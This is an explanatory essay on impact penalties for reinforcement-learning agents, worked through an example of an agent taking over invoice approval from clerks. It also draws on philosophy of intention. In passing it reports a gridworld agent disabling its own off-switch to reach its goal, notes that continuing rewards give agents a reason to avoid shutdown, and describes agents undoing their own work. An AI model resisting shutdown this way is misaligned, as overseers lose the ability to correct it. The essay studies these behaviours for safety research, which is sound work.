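# Requested delegation and baseline-relative impact penalties

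## How impact penalties work and what requested delegation is

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed the world. The idea comes from research on reinforcement learning, a way of training software in which an agent tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for what it does, and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most reward. A designer can usually describe the job in the reward easily, but it is far harder to describe everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. The inventors of impact penalties hoped that a general penalty on change would cover whatever the designer had not thought of.

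Most of this research deals with changes that nobody wanted. In requested delegation, a less familiar case, a person or firm tells the agent to take over work that people have been doing, and those people lose their part in it as a direct result. Whether an impact penalty can account for that loss depends on how the penalty works.

### The penalty

An agent that earns reward only for its task has no reason to avoid damaging anything else. Researchers call this the side-effects problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of an agent that has to carry a box across a room without breaking the vases on the way, and another that has to remove a computer virus without needlessly deleting files. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers more powerful systems, which could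 filter the spam out of an email account by shutting down the internet.

One can think of the ideal reward as having two parts, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, do. The first part covers the task. The second covers how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task may be, and designers get it wrong more often, because it has to provide for everything that can happen outside the job. There is a shortcut, though. People have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so an agent that leaves things roughly as they are will seldom go badly wrong. An impact penalty writes that rough guess into the reward:

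total reward = task reward − penalty weight × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is the real or hypothetical state with which one compares the present state. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between the two into a number, and the penalty weight fixes how much task reward a unit of deviation costs. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that takes action aₜ in state sₜ receives

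r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ the state that follows the action, s′ₜ₊₁ the baseline state at the same moment, d the deviation measure and β the penalty weight. Armstrong and Levinstein had written much the same thing as U = u − μR, with μ as the weight. Lindner and colleagues call the weight λ and find that the general form fits most of the proposals in the literature.

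A penalty of this kind is more flexible than a prohibition because the agent can accept the penalty when the reward is large enough. A rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid it to cook an omelette, however much anyone wanted one, because breaking eggs is irreversible. With a suitably weighted penalty, the agent still breaks the eggs but walks around the vase, which takes a little longer.

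The choice of deviation measure matters as much as the weight. A crude measure that checks only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline would penalize one broken vase as much as a hundred, since neither can be mended. Finer measures track how much has become impossible, and the best known of them count the states or goals that the agent could still reach. Armstrong and Levinstein instead suggested a comparison across millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, on the theory that no agent could remake the world without disturbing some of them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one of the goal-counting measures and replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts while the agent runs.

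### Three baselines

The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, the state of the world when the agent's operators switched it on. To keep the agent's actions reversible, the penalty grows as the agent moves the world further from that state or makes it harder to restore. This works well when only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem that otherwise arises with a toy restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the dish, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt first. They call this interference, meaning that the agent acts to stop a change it did not cause because the penalty counts that change.

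The inaction baseline removes that reason. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since its operators switched it on, so the agent is meant to be penalized only for its own effects. The customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent acts, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal. Armstrong and Levinstein used a closely related baseline, the world in which the AI never turned on. They gave that world a definite probability by imagining that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two baselines can differ, because an agent's presence may change its surroundings even if it never acts. For example, a firm may reassign its staff on the day it installs the software.

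The inaction baseline has its own flaw, which is that it can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Suppose a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. Once it has collected its reward, it does best to put the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting, which means undoing one's own earlier effects to return towards the baseline. Offsetting is not always bad. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks something over.

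The stepwise baseline was a response to the vase-on-the-belt problem. It is the state that would hold now if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of the last one. Each action is penalized only once, at the same time as it is rewarded, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. However, this design misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Designers deal with this by using inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on. They compare a rollout from the present state with one from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, so the penalty applies to the action that put it on the belt.

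All three baselines describe what happens by default, not what ought to happen. In the doomed vase example, the inaction baseline includes the breakage that the agent's task is to prevent. Lindner and colleagues add the case of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. Doing nothing on a motorway ends in a crash, so inaction is a poor standard of safe conduct there, and in 2021 they still regarded the design of safe baselines for such tasks as an open problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms, noting that work on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a value for judging how well the agent performs. So even when a penalty registers a lost human role, it shows only that the agent has changed something, and whether the change is bad needs a separate argument.

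### Requested delegation and displacement

The principal is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent carries out. Requested delegation is a principal's explicit instruction that the agent take over work or decisions that people have handled until now. A manager who asks an agent for advice and then decides for herself has not delegated in this sense, and neither has a firm whose agent takes over somebody's work without being told to. The second case is an ordinary side effect of the kind impact penalties were designed to catch. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line between consultation and production in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. They find that its users mostly want work done, such as fixing software, drafting documents or analysing data.

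Displacement is the loss of a human role through such a handover. The role may have belonged to an employee, or to the principal herself if she used to make the decision that she now leaves to the agent. A role is smaller than a job. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use the company's Claude models, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring and reorganised roles. A count of dismissals would show little displacement at such companies, even where software had taken over work that people used to do.

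People already hand over many whole tasks to AI. Anthropic (2026) reports in its January *Economic Index* that 32% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, were "directive" in November 2025, meaning that the user set a task and Claude completed it with minimal back-and-forth. The share was 27% in January 2025 and 39% in August, so it has not risen steadily. It only loosely measures delegation in the sense used here, because a directive conversation may concern a single translation that nobody would otherwise have made, and so displaces no one. It also leaves out much of the work that people now give to agents that run for hours. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. As tasks get larger, one of them is more likely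 to be the main part of somebody's role.

### The invoice example

Suppose that three clerks at a firm approve supplier invoices. They check each invoice against the order and the delivery, query the odd ones and release the payment. The firm then asks an agent to take over the work. Something close to this is already happening at the software company Boomi, whose chief executive told Dina (2026), in *‘10 times more work before 10 times less’*, that AI now reviews and makes about half of its accounts payable payments, with humans still involved.

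The agent earns a task reward of 50 for the finished work. The penalty calculation uses ten tasks that the firm might face in the future, all equally likely. Eight do not depend on the clerks, but two need clerks who can still approve invoices by hand. For example, the agent's system might fail in the week when suppliers expect payment, or an auditor might want people to recheck a disputed batch from the paper files. The deviation is the share of future tasks that are possible in the baseline but not in the present state.

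In the baseline, the firm's clerks still do the work and stay practiced, so all ten future tasks are possible. After a full handover, the clerks have moved to other work or left, nobody keeps up the skill, and two of the ten tasks are no longer possible. The deviation is 2/10, or 0.2. With a penalty weight of 100, the agent's penalty for the full handover is 100 × 0.2 = 20. Each future task the firm loses adds 10 to the penalty, up to 100 if it loses all ten.

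These numbers are invented, and the example is simplified. The general formula applies a penalty at every time step, but here the whole handover is one event with one reward and one penalty. The example also assumes that the clerks' ability disappears along with their role, and the evidence for that is thin. Anthropic (2026), in its June *Economic Index* report, linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage and found that those who delegated most said they were learning as much as everyone else. But people are bad at noticing their own skills fade, and the report does not rule out that skills are eroding. The survey also covered people who use Claude themselves, unlike a clerk whose employer has handed her work to an agent.

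The example's most generous simplification is to assume, for now, a deviation measure that reflects what the clerks can do. The best-known measures instead count what the agent could still achieve.

Under that assumption, an impact penalty can fail to prevent the loss of the clerks' role in four ways when the firm itself asked for the handover. The task reward may outweigh the penalty, as 50 outweighs 20, so the agent goes ahead anyway. The baseline may already include the loss, so the comparison shows no change. The deviation measure may leave out the clerks' abilities. Or the designer may count as side effects only changes that the principal did not ask for, which exempts the loss by definition.

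## Why the task reward pays for the impact of the task

The invoice agent goes ahead with the handover because the reward of 50 is larger than the penalty of 20. The penalty applies even though the firm asked for the handover, including the end of the clerks' role. Standard penalties apply to every deviation from the baseline, whether or not anyone wanted it, so the task reward must be large enough to outweigh the penalty for whatever the task requires. A designer can add a separate rule that exempts requested effects.

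### Eggs and vases

The agent that Krakovna and colleagues describe breaks the eggs but spares the vase, although nothing in the penalty marks the eggs as part of the job. It does this because it would lose the whole reward for the omelette if it spared the eggs, but loses only a moment by going around the vase.

For example, suppose that breaking either the vase or the eggs adds 10 to the penalty, that walking around the vase reduces the task reward by 2, and that making the omelette earns 50. The agent walks around the vase, since losing 2 is better than incurring a penalty of 10. It still breaks the eggs and incurs the penalty, since avoiding it would mean giving up 50.

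Victoria Krakovna restated the principle in a later post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). She describes a penalty on all impact, with the task reward compensating for the impact that the task needs. She thinks this is reasonable because the reward function is meant to cover what the agent should do, which includes the effects that the task needs.

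An agent built this way therefore separates effects by how much reward it would lose by avoiding them. This often matches what people want, but not always. If every way of making an omelette filled the kitchen with smoke, the agent would fill the kitchen with smoke for the same reason that it breaks the eggs. The same applies to the clerks' role once the firm has asked the agent to take it over. The agent cannot do the job without ending the role, and its calculation is the same whether the firm wants the clerks gone or merely accepts that they will go.

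### A cost that every plan shares

Suppose that the agent has several plans for completing its task. Plan p earns task reward r(p) and causes deviation d(p). One can split the deviation into two parts, d(p) = E + s(p). E comes from entailed displacement, the part of the loss that occurs in every way of carrying out the request. The rest, s(p), varies from plan to plan and includes separable displacement, which some plans avoid. With penalty weight β, the total reward for plan p is

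r(p) − β·E − β·s(p)

To choose between plan p and another plan q, the agent compares their totals. The difference between them is

[r(p) − β·s(p)] − [r(q) − β·s(q)]

The term β·E has dropped out, because both plans contain it. However large the entailed displacement is, it cannot make the agent prefer one way of doing the task to another. It matters only when the agent compares its best plan, p*, with doing nothing, which earns no reward and incurs no penalty. The agent acts as long as

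r(p*) − β·s(p*) > β·E

So the penalty on entailed displacement can stop the agent from acting, but it cannot change how the agent acts.

In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, Alexander Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2020), proved the general rule behind this. A plan with more reward and more impact beats a milder one exactly when the extra reward exceeds the extra impact times the weight. He illustrates it with a choice of chores. Mowing a lawn takes one hour and pays $20, and a newspaper round takes four hours and pays $45. For someone who values an hour at $10, the newspaper round is worth doing on its own, with a net gain of $5, but mowing is better, with a net gain of $10. The hour that both jobs take doesn't affect the choice between them. The newspaper round's three extra hours bring in only $25, so it is the better choice only if an hour is worth less than about $8.33.

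Sometimes designers calculate the penalty in a way that adds the same amount to every remaining plan, even though the agent could have avoided the harm. Vika gives the example of a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination, with a red light and a pedestrian further along the road. Under a stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian as soon as it accelerates, because the car would hit him if the agent did nothing more. Braking later doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no incentive to stop at the light.

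Experiments with simple grid worlds show that a penalty shared by every successful route cancels out in practice. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adapted the puzzle game Sokoban so that the agent had to collect two or three coins with the same number of boxes in its way. Coins disappear when collected, so no route to success is reversible. The agent can save time by pushing boxes against walls, where it can never get them back, or it can take longer and go around them.

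One agent earned a bonus for being able to return to the starting state. Collecting coins lost it that bonus however carefully it moved, so it took the quick route and stranded two boxes in the smaller game and three in the larger, as many as an agent with no bonus. Another agent earned a bonus for the future tasks it could still complete. It also lost the tasks involving coins whatever it did, but it could keep the ones involving boxes, and it stranded no boxes in the smaller game. Only an approximate version could run on the larger game, where it stranded about one box per game.

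The bonus for future tasks works like a penalty for losing them. For both Sokoban agents, the loss shared by the routes cancels out, but the cruder bonus then leaves no difference between the routes. Krakovna and colleagues had found the same problem with a penalty based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline. In their test, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, and both available routes made the starting state unreachable. Both routes therefore received the maximum penalty, and under all three baselines the agent pushed the box permanently into a corner. Such a measure would penalize a careful handover of the clerks' work as much as a careless one.

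### The invoices worked through

Suppose first that the firm has asked the agent to deal with the invoices without saying that it must do all of them. The agent could leave one in ten to the clerks. Assume that the reward is proportional to the work done, and that a tenth of the invoices is enough to keep the clerks in practice, so that all ten future tasks remain possible and there is no penalty. This mixed plan then earns 45, while the full handover earns 50 − 20 = 30. The agent prefers the mixed plan because taking on the last tenth of the invoices would add only 5 to the reward but 20 to the penalty.

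In this case the penalty protects a human role, as it would at any weight above 25. It works because the firm's request allows a plan in which the clerks keep some of the work.

Suppose the firm has instead asked the agent to take the clerks off invoices altogether. The mixed plan no longer fulfils the request, so it earns 0. The full handover still earns 30, and the agent carries it out. The clerks lose what they would have lost before, and the penalty is still 20, so the only difference is that no acceptable plan avoids the loss.

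A weight above 50 / 0.2 = 250 would still block the handover, because the penalty for its deviation of 0.2 would exceed its reward of 50. But the same weight applies to everything else the agent does, so the agent would also refuse every other 50-point task with an unavoidable deviation of 0.2, such as replacing an old stock database that two future tasks depend on. A weight can block the handover alone only if the handover earns less reward per unit of unavoidable deviation than every other job the firm wants done. That seems unlikely for work that the firm has specifically asked the agent to take over.

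The penalty does better with losses that the agent can avoid. Suppose that the clerks have a paper manual on approving invoices by hand. If the agent discards it during the handover, the firm loses a third future task, because temporary staff could no longer learn the work from it in an emergency. Keeping the manual up to date costs the agent 1 point of task reward. At a weight of 100, discarding it leaves 50 − 30 = 20 and keeping it leaves 49 − 20 = 29, so the agent keeps it. What the agent does at other weights is as follows:

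| Penalty weight | Hand over, discard manual | Hand over, keep manual | Do nothing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.5 | 48 | 0 | Discards the manual |
| 100 | 20 | 29 | 0 | Keeps the manual |
| 240 | −22 | 1 | 0 | Keeps the manual |
| 260 | −28 | −3 | 0 | Refuses the handover |

Any weight between 10 and 245 saves the manual but not the clerks' role. The handover's impact cancels out when the two totals are compared. If the handover made the firm lose four future tasks instead of two, the totals at a weight of 100 would fall from 20 and 29 to 0 and 9. The gap would still be 9, and the agent would treat the manual as before.

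### Choosing the penalty weight

The penalty on entailed displacement can still matter if its weight is high enough to stop the agent from acting, but the usual way of setting the weight rules this out. In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest weight that still allows the agent to complete its current task.

How designers define completion also matters. Krakovna and colleagues required the full task reward for the exact agents in their experiments but accepted 90% of it for the approximate ones. In the invoice example, the mixed plan earns 45 out of 50, or 90%, so designers who accept that threshold can keep a high penalty weight and leave the clerks a tenth of the invoices. If they insist on the full 50, they have to bring the weight below 25, and the agent then takes the last tenth as well, even where the request leaves room for the clerks.

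In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight differently. They tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score on a separate performance measure, which was hidden from the agent and represented the designer's true preferences. A designer who wanted the clerks to stay could include that in the hidden score, and the search might then select a weight that blocks the handover. But the decision to keep the clerks would come from the designer's score, and a firm that has asked for the handover is unlikely to score it as a failure.

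The same pattern appears in attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes any change in the agent's ability to earn a set of other rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested it in small grid worlds where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run. They divided the penalty by the total the agent could have earned on the other rewards by doing nothing. The agent can earn none of those rewards after the run ends, so reaching the goal always causes the largest possible loss, a ratio of exactly 1. If the penalty has weight λ, the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ.

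Above a weight of 1, therefore, the agent never reaches the goal. Below 1, the loss is the same for every route, so it cannot affect which one the agent takes. Pushing a crate into a corner on the way caused a separate loss, so the agent still avoided doing that except when the weight was very low.

A weight can sometimes block a particular task. In one of their test worlds, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its own off-switch. A version of the agent that looked just one step ahead left the switch alone only at weights above 1, where it would have given up on every other goal too. A version that simulated later steps left the switch alone at a weight of 0.67 and still completed its tasks elsewhere. It compared a future in which it was running with one in which it was shut down, so it calculated a much larger penalty for disabling the switch. An entailed effect can therefore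 stop one task without stopping the rest, but only if it is unusually large for the reward on offer, and the clerks' two future tasks out of ten are not a large enough effect.

Finding a workable weight is also difficult. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might take a million steps with no effect, and that the next step might skip the safe range and make the agent dangerous. Lindner and colleagues note that this can happen with any fixed step size. There may also be no safe range. If people notice that a powerful AI has done anything, the news may affect economic policy or the future of AI research, so even a modest success could count as a large impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people may misjudge whether they are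 still in the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

In the manual example, the range of weights that work can quickly disappear. If the agent lost 15 points instead of 1 by keeping the manual, only weights between 150 and 175 would make it hand over the work and keep the manual. A designer who lowered the weight from 200 to 100 in one step would see the agent go from doing nothing to throwing the manual away. If the agent lost 20 points by keeping the manual, no weight would work.

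Evidence also suggests that the range can be wide enough to use. Turner and colleagues found that they could apparently lower the weight until the agent became effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied the method to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. The agent completed its task with modest overhead and avoided many side effects.

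TurnTrout also gives a condition that guarantees a safe range of penalty weights. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable one, and that the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in reward. Once the penalty weight is low enough for a reasonable plan to appear, designers can lower it by another factor of three before a catastrophic plan becomes attractive. The main difficulty is knowing whether catastrophes have that much more impact on the chosen measure.

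None of this helps the clerks, because the designers consider the handover they asked for one of the reasonable plans. There is no penalty weight at which the agent completes the handover and leaves the clerks their role. As the designers lower the weight from 1,000, the agent does nothing until the weight falls below 245, and then it takes over all the invoices.

The entailed loss does have an indirect effect, because it limits how high designers can set the weight. The cancellation leaves this out by holding the weight fixed. The weight can go up to 245 when two future tasks are lost in the handover, but it would have to stay below 122.5 if four were lost. The agent would then give up only half as much task reward to prevent any further loss. The penalty therefore protects people less from avoidable losses when the request unavoidably takes more from them.

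A well-chosen weight also cannot make up for a poor deviation measure. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the penalty depends on the total mass of waste. One reaction may produce a little toxic waste and another a lot of harmless waste. A high weight keeps the plant closed, and any lower weight may favour the toxic reaction.

### When the assumptions do not hold

The derivation assumes that the agent has one known task. If it can choose among tasks, the penalty for displacement no longer applies to all its options. Suppose that the firm asks only for a cheaper way of paying suppliers. The agent might persuade the suppliers to send fewer, larger invoices, which earns 40 and keeps the clerks in practice. The full handover is still worth only 30 after the penalty of 20, so the penalty changes which plan the agent chooses. A broad request therefore gives the penalty more influence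 than a narrow one, because the agent can look for a plan that avoids the loss.

The derivation also holds the reward fixed, although the firm that wants the work done may set it. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward and the weight by the same factor leaves the agent's best course of action unchanged. The effect of a weight therefore depends on the size of the reward. At a weight of 260 the agent refuses a handover worth 50 points, but if the firm values the same handover at 500, the total is 500 − 52 = 448 and the agent accepts. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend a task reward with an upper bound that is fairly easy to get close to, so that the agent cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous reward. With a bound of 50 and a weight of 100, the agent would never accept a deviation above 0.5. That rules out drastic plans, but the handover, at 0.2, is well within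 the limit, and only a penalty that no reward could outweigh would stop it.

The timing of the reward matters too. The example treats the handover as a single event, but under the inaction baseline the penalty recurs for as long as the clerks are out of practice. If the agent received a single reward of 50 and a penalty of 20 each month, its total would be -10 after three months, and it would gain by giving the work back, which is a case of offsetting. Vika suggests rewarding every state in which the task is complete. The agent would then earn 50 a month against a penalty of 20, and the result would be the same as before. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to keep the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other harm in those states, and that an agent earning a continuing reward has a reason to avoid being shut down.

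Finally, the derivation assumes that designers set the weight using tasks like the one at hand. The right value varies considerably between problems, in AI safety and elsewhere. *Evaluating the solution performance of the augmented Lagrangian function on Ising machines* (2026), a paper on optimisation hardware, notes that a suitable penalty coefficient is hard to specify in advance. The common remedy in that field is to start with a low coefficient and raise it until the solution meets the constraints. Designers of agents have good reason to start high instead, because an agent with too low a weight may do real damage before anyone corrects it.

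Suppose the firm's designers set the weight while the agent was sorting mail and filing, jobs worth 50 points with an unavoidable deviation of no more than 0.05. They could set the weight just below 1,000, and the agent would still do all of these jobs. If the firm then told it to take over the invoices, the total would be about 50 − 200 = −150, and the agent would refuse. The loss of the clerks' role would decide the outcome here, but to the firm, the agent would seem to have stopped working for no good reason. Designers who followed the rule from the future-tasks paper would lower the weight to just below 250, where the agent would take on the invoices.

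## What a request to delegate covers

A designer can exempt whatever the principal asked for from the penalty, instead of relying on the penalty weight. The designer then needs a way to tell which changes the request covers. This is difficult because the firm's instruction may be a single sentence, and the handover has many effects that the sentence doesn't mention.

A delegation has three kinds of effects. The principal asks for some. The request entails others, which occur however the agent carries it out. The rest result from how the agent does the job or from what people do afterwards, and someone could prevent them without abandoning the job.

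### Three ways of asking

The firm's instruction to the agent might be "replace the clerks", "approve the invoices yourself" or "get the invoices approved". With any of these, the clerks may lose their role, their skill may fade for lack of practice, and the firm may lose the ability to check the agent because nobody on the staff can still tell a sound approval from a bad one.

| Instruction | Clerks lose their role | Clerks' skill fades | Firm cannot check the agent |
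|---|---|---|---|
| "Replace the clerks" | Asked for | Merely follows | Merely follows |
| "Approve the invoices yourself" | Entailed | Merely follows | Merely follows |
| "Get the invoices approved" | Merely follows | Merely follows | Merely follows |

"Replace the clerks" explicitly asks for the clerks to lose their role. "Approve the invoices yourself" does not mention the clerks, but it entails that they stop approving invoices, because they cannot decide on invoices that the agent decides on. It does not entail that they lose the rest of their role, since they might still telephone suppliers about unusual invoices. "Get the invoices approved" entails neither loss. The agent could match each invoice with its order and delivery and let the clerks make the decision. If the agent makes the decision too, the clerks lose their role because of the plan it chose.

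The wording makes no difference to the other two effects. Clerks who have moved to another department could spend a morning each month approving old invoices by hand, and the firm could compare their decisions with the agent's. That would take some effort, but it is compatible even with a request to "replace the clerks".

The deviation of 0.2 in the invoice example measures only the loss of the clerks' skill, since it counts the two future tasks that depend on that skill, although the example has so far treated the role and the skill as a single loss. Suppose practice mornings keep both tasks possible and reduce the agent's task reward by 3 points. At a penalty weight of 100, the handover then earns 47 with practice and 30 without it, so the agent arranges the practice, as it would at any weight above 15. The clerks still lose their role, but the firm keeps people who know the work.

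If the designer exempts the fading skill along with the role, the totals become 47 and 50, and the agent drops the practice mornings. Exempting an entailed effect does less damage, because penalizing it could only make the agent refuse the job. In practice, the most important boundary is between what a request entails and what merely follows from it.

### Would the job have failed?

One can test whether a request covers an effect by asking whether the principal would consider the job a failure without that effect. A firm that said "replace the clerks" would consider the job a failure if the clerks were still approving invoices a year later, but not if they merely remembered how to approve them. A firm that said "get the invoices approved" would have no complaint in either case, as long as suppliers were paid.

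The test comes from philosophers who distinguish the effects a person intends from those they merely foresee. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, discusses Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. His plan would not have failed if nobody had died, so he did not intend the deaths even if he foresaw them, but the court still convicted him of murder.

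*The possibility test for intentions* (Pruss, 2020) derives a version of the test from two premises. The first is that an intention that includes an effect could not be the same intention without it. The second is that anyone who acts on such an intention without bringing about the effect has not fully succeeded. So if an action could fully succeed without the effect, the intention did not include it. In this form the test only rules effects out, and does not show that people intend everything that has to accompany their success.

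This limit matters for "approve the invoices yourself". The agent cannot follow that instruction while the clerks do the approving, but the firm may not have wanted the clerks to stop. Duff describes a similar case, in which a man desperate to leave London boards the first available plane, knowing it is going to Manchester, a city he dislikes. If the plane lands at Luton instead, his plan has not failed. Similarly, a firm that only wants to pay its suppliers faster might be content to find the clerks still approving invoices. The result of the test can therefore depend on whether one judges failure by the instruction's wording or by the reason for giving it, and the agent may know only the wording.

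The reason also affects whether the lost role was a means or a by-product. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) counts both a person's ends and their means to those ends as strictly intended, even when the person regrets the means. The firm therefore intends to end the clerks' roles if it wants to save three salaries, but may only foresee that the roles will end if it wants faster payments.

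Much of the debate about this distinction concerns the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The standard example contrasts a pilot who bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, with one who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale.

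Under the doctrine, intended harm is harder to justify than foreseen harm. An exemption for requested effects uses the same distinction for the opposite purpose, because the requested loss is the one the agent is not penalized for. The philosophical test may help a designer find out what the firm asked for, but it provides no reason to leave the requested loss out of the penalty. Whether the firm's consent settles the matter is a separate moral question.

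The doctrine also doesn't excuse every unintended harm. Foot describes merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They did not need anyone to die, but they were as much murderers as gravediggers who sold the same oil to create business for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that plausible versions of the doctrine require people to minimize the harm they foresee and to consider less harmful alternatives. For the firm, this would mean something like the practice mornings. Exempting fading skill from the penalty removes the reason the penalty gives the agent to arrange them.

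### The problem of closeness

The failure test becomes unreliable when people describe their aims very narrowly. Foot imagines cave explorers trapped by rising floodwater behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. They blow him up with a stick of dynamite, then explain that they wanted only to blast him out of the cave, not to kill him. Nobody would accept this explanation, even though, strictly speaking, their escape did not require his death. Foot asks how closely an effect must be tied to someone's aim before it counts as part of that aim.

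The morale bomber can argue the same way. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, report Jonathan Bennett's argument that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, the plan would still have worked. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, states the objection in general form, as the claim that intentions are so fine-grained that people need hardly ever intend harm. A firm could similarly say that it meant only to remove the clerks' names from the payment system, not to end their role.

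Such narrow descriptions make the doctrine of double effect excuse too much, but they make an exemption for requested effects cover too little. Hardly anything counts as requested, so the penalty applies to nearly every effect of the handover. A broad description is the greater danger here, because skill may fade so reliably once people stop practising that a designer treats the fading as part of the request and exempts it from the penalty.

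Duff first suggests asking whether the connection is logical or only a matter of experience. Someone who intends to hide a corpse also intends to prevent its burial, because a burial would mean the hiding had failed. Someone who drinks a bottle of whisky does not intend the hangover, even if it is certain to follow. By this criterion, the request "approve the invoices yourself" includes the clerks no longer approving them, but it does not include their fading skill, which is a consequence like the hangover.

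But Duff doubts that logic alone can draw the line. A man who blows up an airliner in flight for the insurance money surely intends to kill the passengers, although we know only from experience that the explosion will kill them. Duff therefore considers counting two effects as inseparable whenever one cannot possibly occur without the other. He admits that he is uncertain about this and that the line may remain partly indeterminate. For example, the clerks could easily still do the work after a month away from invoices, but after fifteen years without practice it would be close to impossible. Their loss of skill might therefore merely follow from the handover at first and become inseparable from it later.

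He also argues that the line sometimes depends on what people owe one another. In one English case, a man obstructed an arrest because he believed the officer had the wrong person, and he claimed he had meant to help the police do their duty. The court convicted him, in effect ruling that an officer making a lawful arrest decides what that duty is. Similarly, a designer who decides that fading skill is part of replacing the clerks may be deciding what the firm owes its staff.

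Others would do without closeness. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, relies on the ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. On that view, few managers who said "replace the clerks" would mean that nobody should remember the work. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether people are harmed because the agent deliberately involves them in something that serves a purpose, even if the harm itself is not useful. Fischer and colleagues object with a case in which Jack wants to ask Mary for a date, so he lies to get Sam out of the library. The lie sends Sam driving to a coffeehouse, and a drunken driver kills him on the way. Jack meets Quinn's definition, although he did not aim at anything like Sam's death.

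Quinn limited his account to harms that violate someone's rights. Without that limit, his account would count the clerks' fading skill as a requested effect, because the firm causes the skill to fade by deliberately taking them off the work. That may be sensible for holding the firm responsible, but as a rule for exemptions it would remove the penalty for a loss the firm never wanted.

The principal's judgement can also shift. Research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A manager who has come to regret the handover may describe its effects differently from one who is pleased with it. It would be safer to ask the firm, before the agent starts, what would count as failure.

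### Causal consequences of the task

Lindner and colleagues propose using causal relations to separate good offsetting from bad. They want an agent to close the front door after going out to the shops, but not to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Opening the door was a step towards the task, while the intact vase is a consequence of completing it, and such consequences are often the reason for the task. Their solution requires a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The states that the goal state directly causes, called its "children", count as consequences of the task. The agent must leave these alone but may undo other effects.

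Suppose the goal state is the agent approving every invoice. An arrow runs from that state to the clerks no longer practising, another from the lack of practice to their fading skill, and a third from the fading skill to the firm's inability to check the agent. If only direct children of the goal state count as task effects, the fading skill is not one. But if the designer doesn't draw the lack of practice as a separate step, the fading skill becomes a direct child and does count.

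Counting only direct children would also leave out some of what the firm wants. Prompt approval leads to prompt payment, which leads suppliers to keep delivering. The designer has to include effects further down the graph to cover the deliveries. By the same rule, the fading skill and the lost ability to check also become task effects. An agent that had to leave all task effects alone could not arrange practice mornings once the skill had begun to fade, because practice would undo a task effect.

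Under the failure test, the clerks' loss of skill falls outside the request, because the firm would not call the job failed if they kept the skill. A causal graph shows what the handover brings about, including effects nobody wanted. Lindner and colleagues also limit their proposal to tasks with a distinct goal state and leave open how to extend it to other tasks. The clerks' work fits that limit poorly because invoices arrive every week.

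### Conditioning on the output or on success

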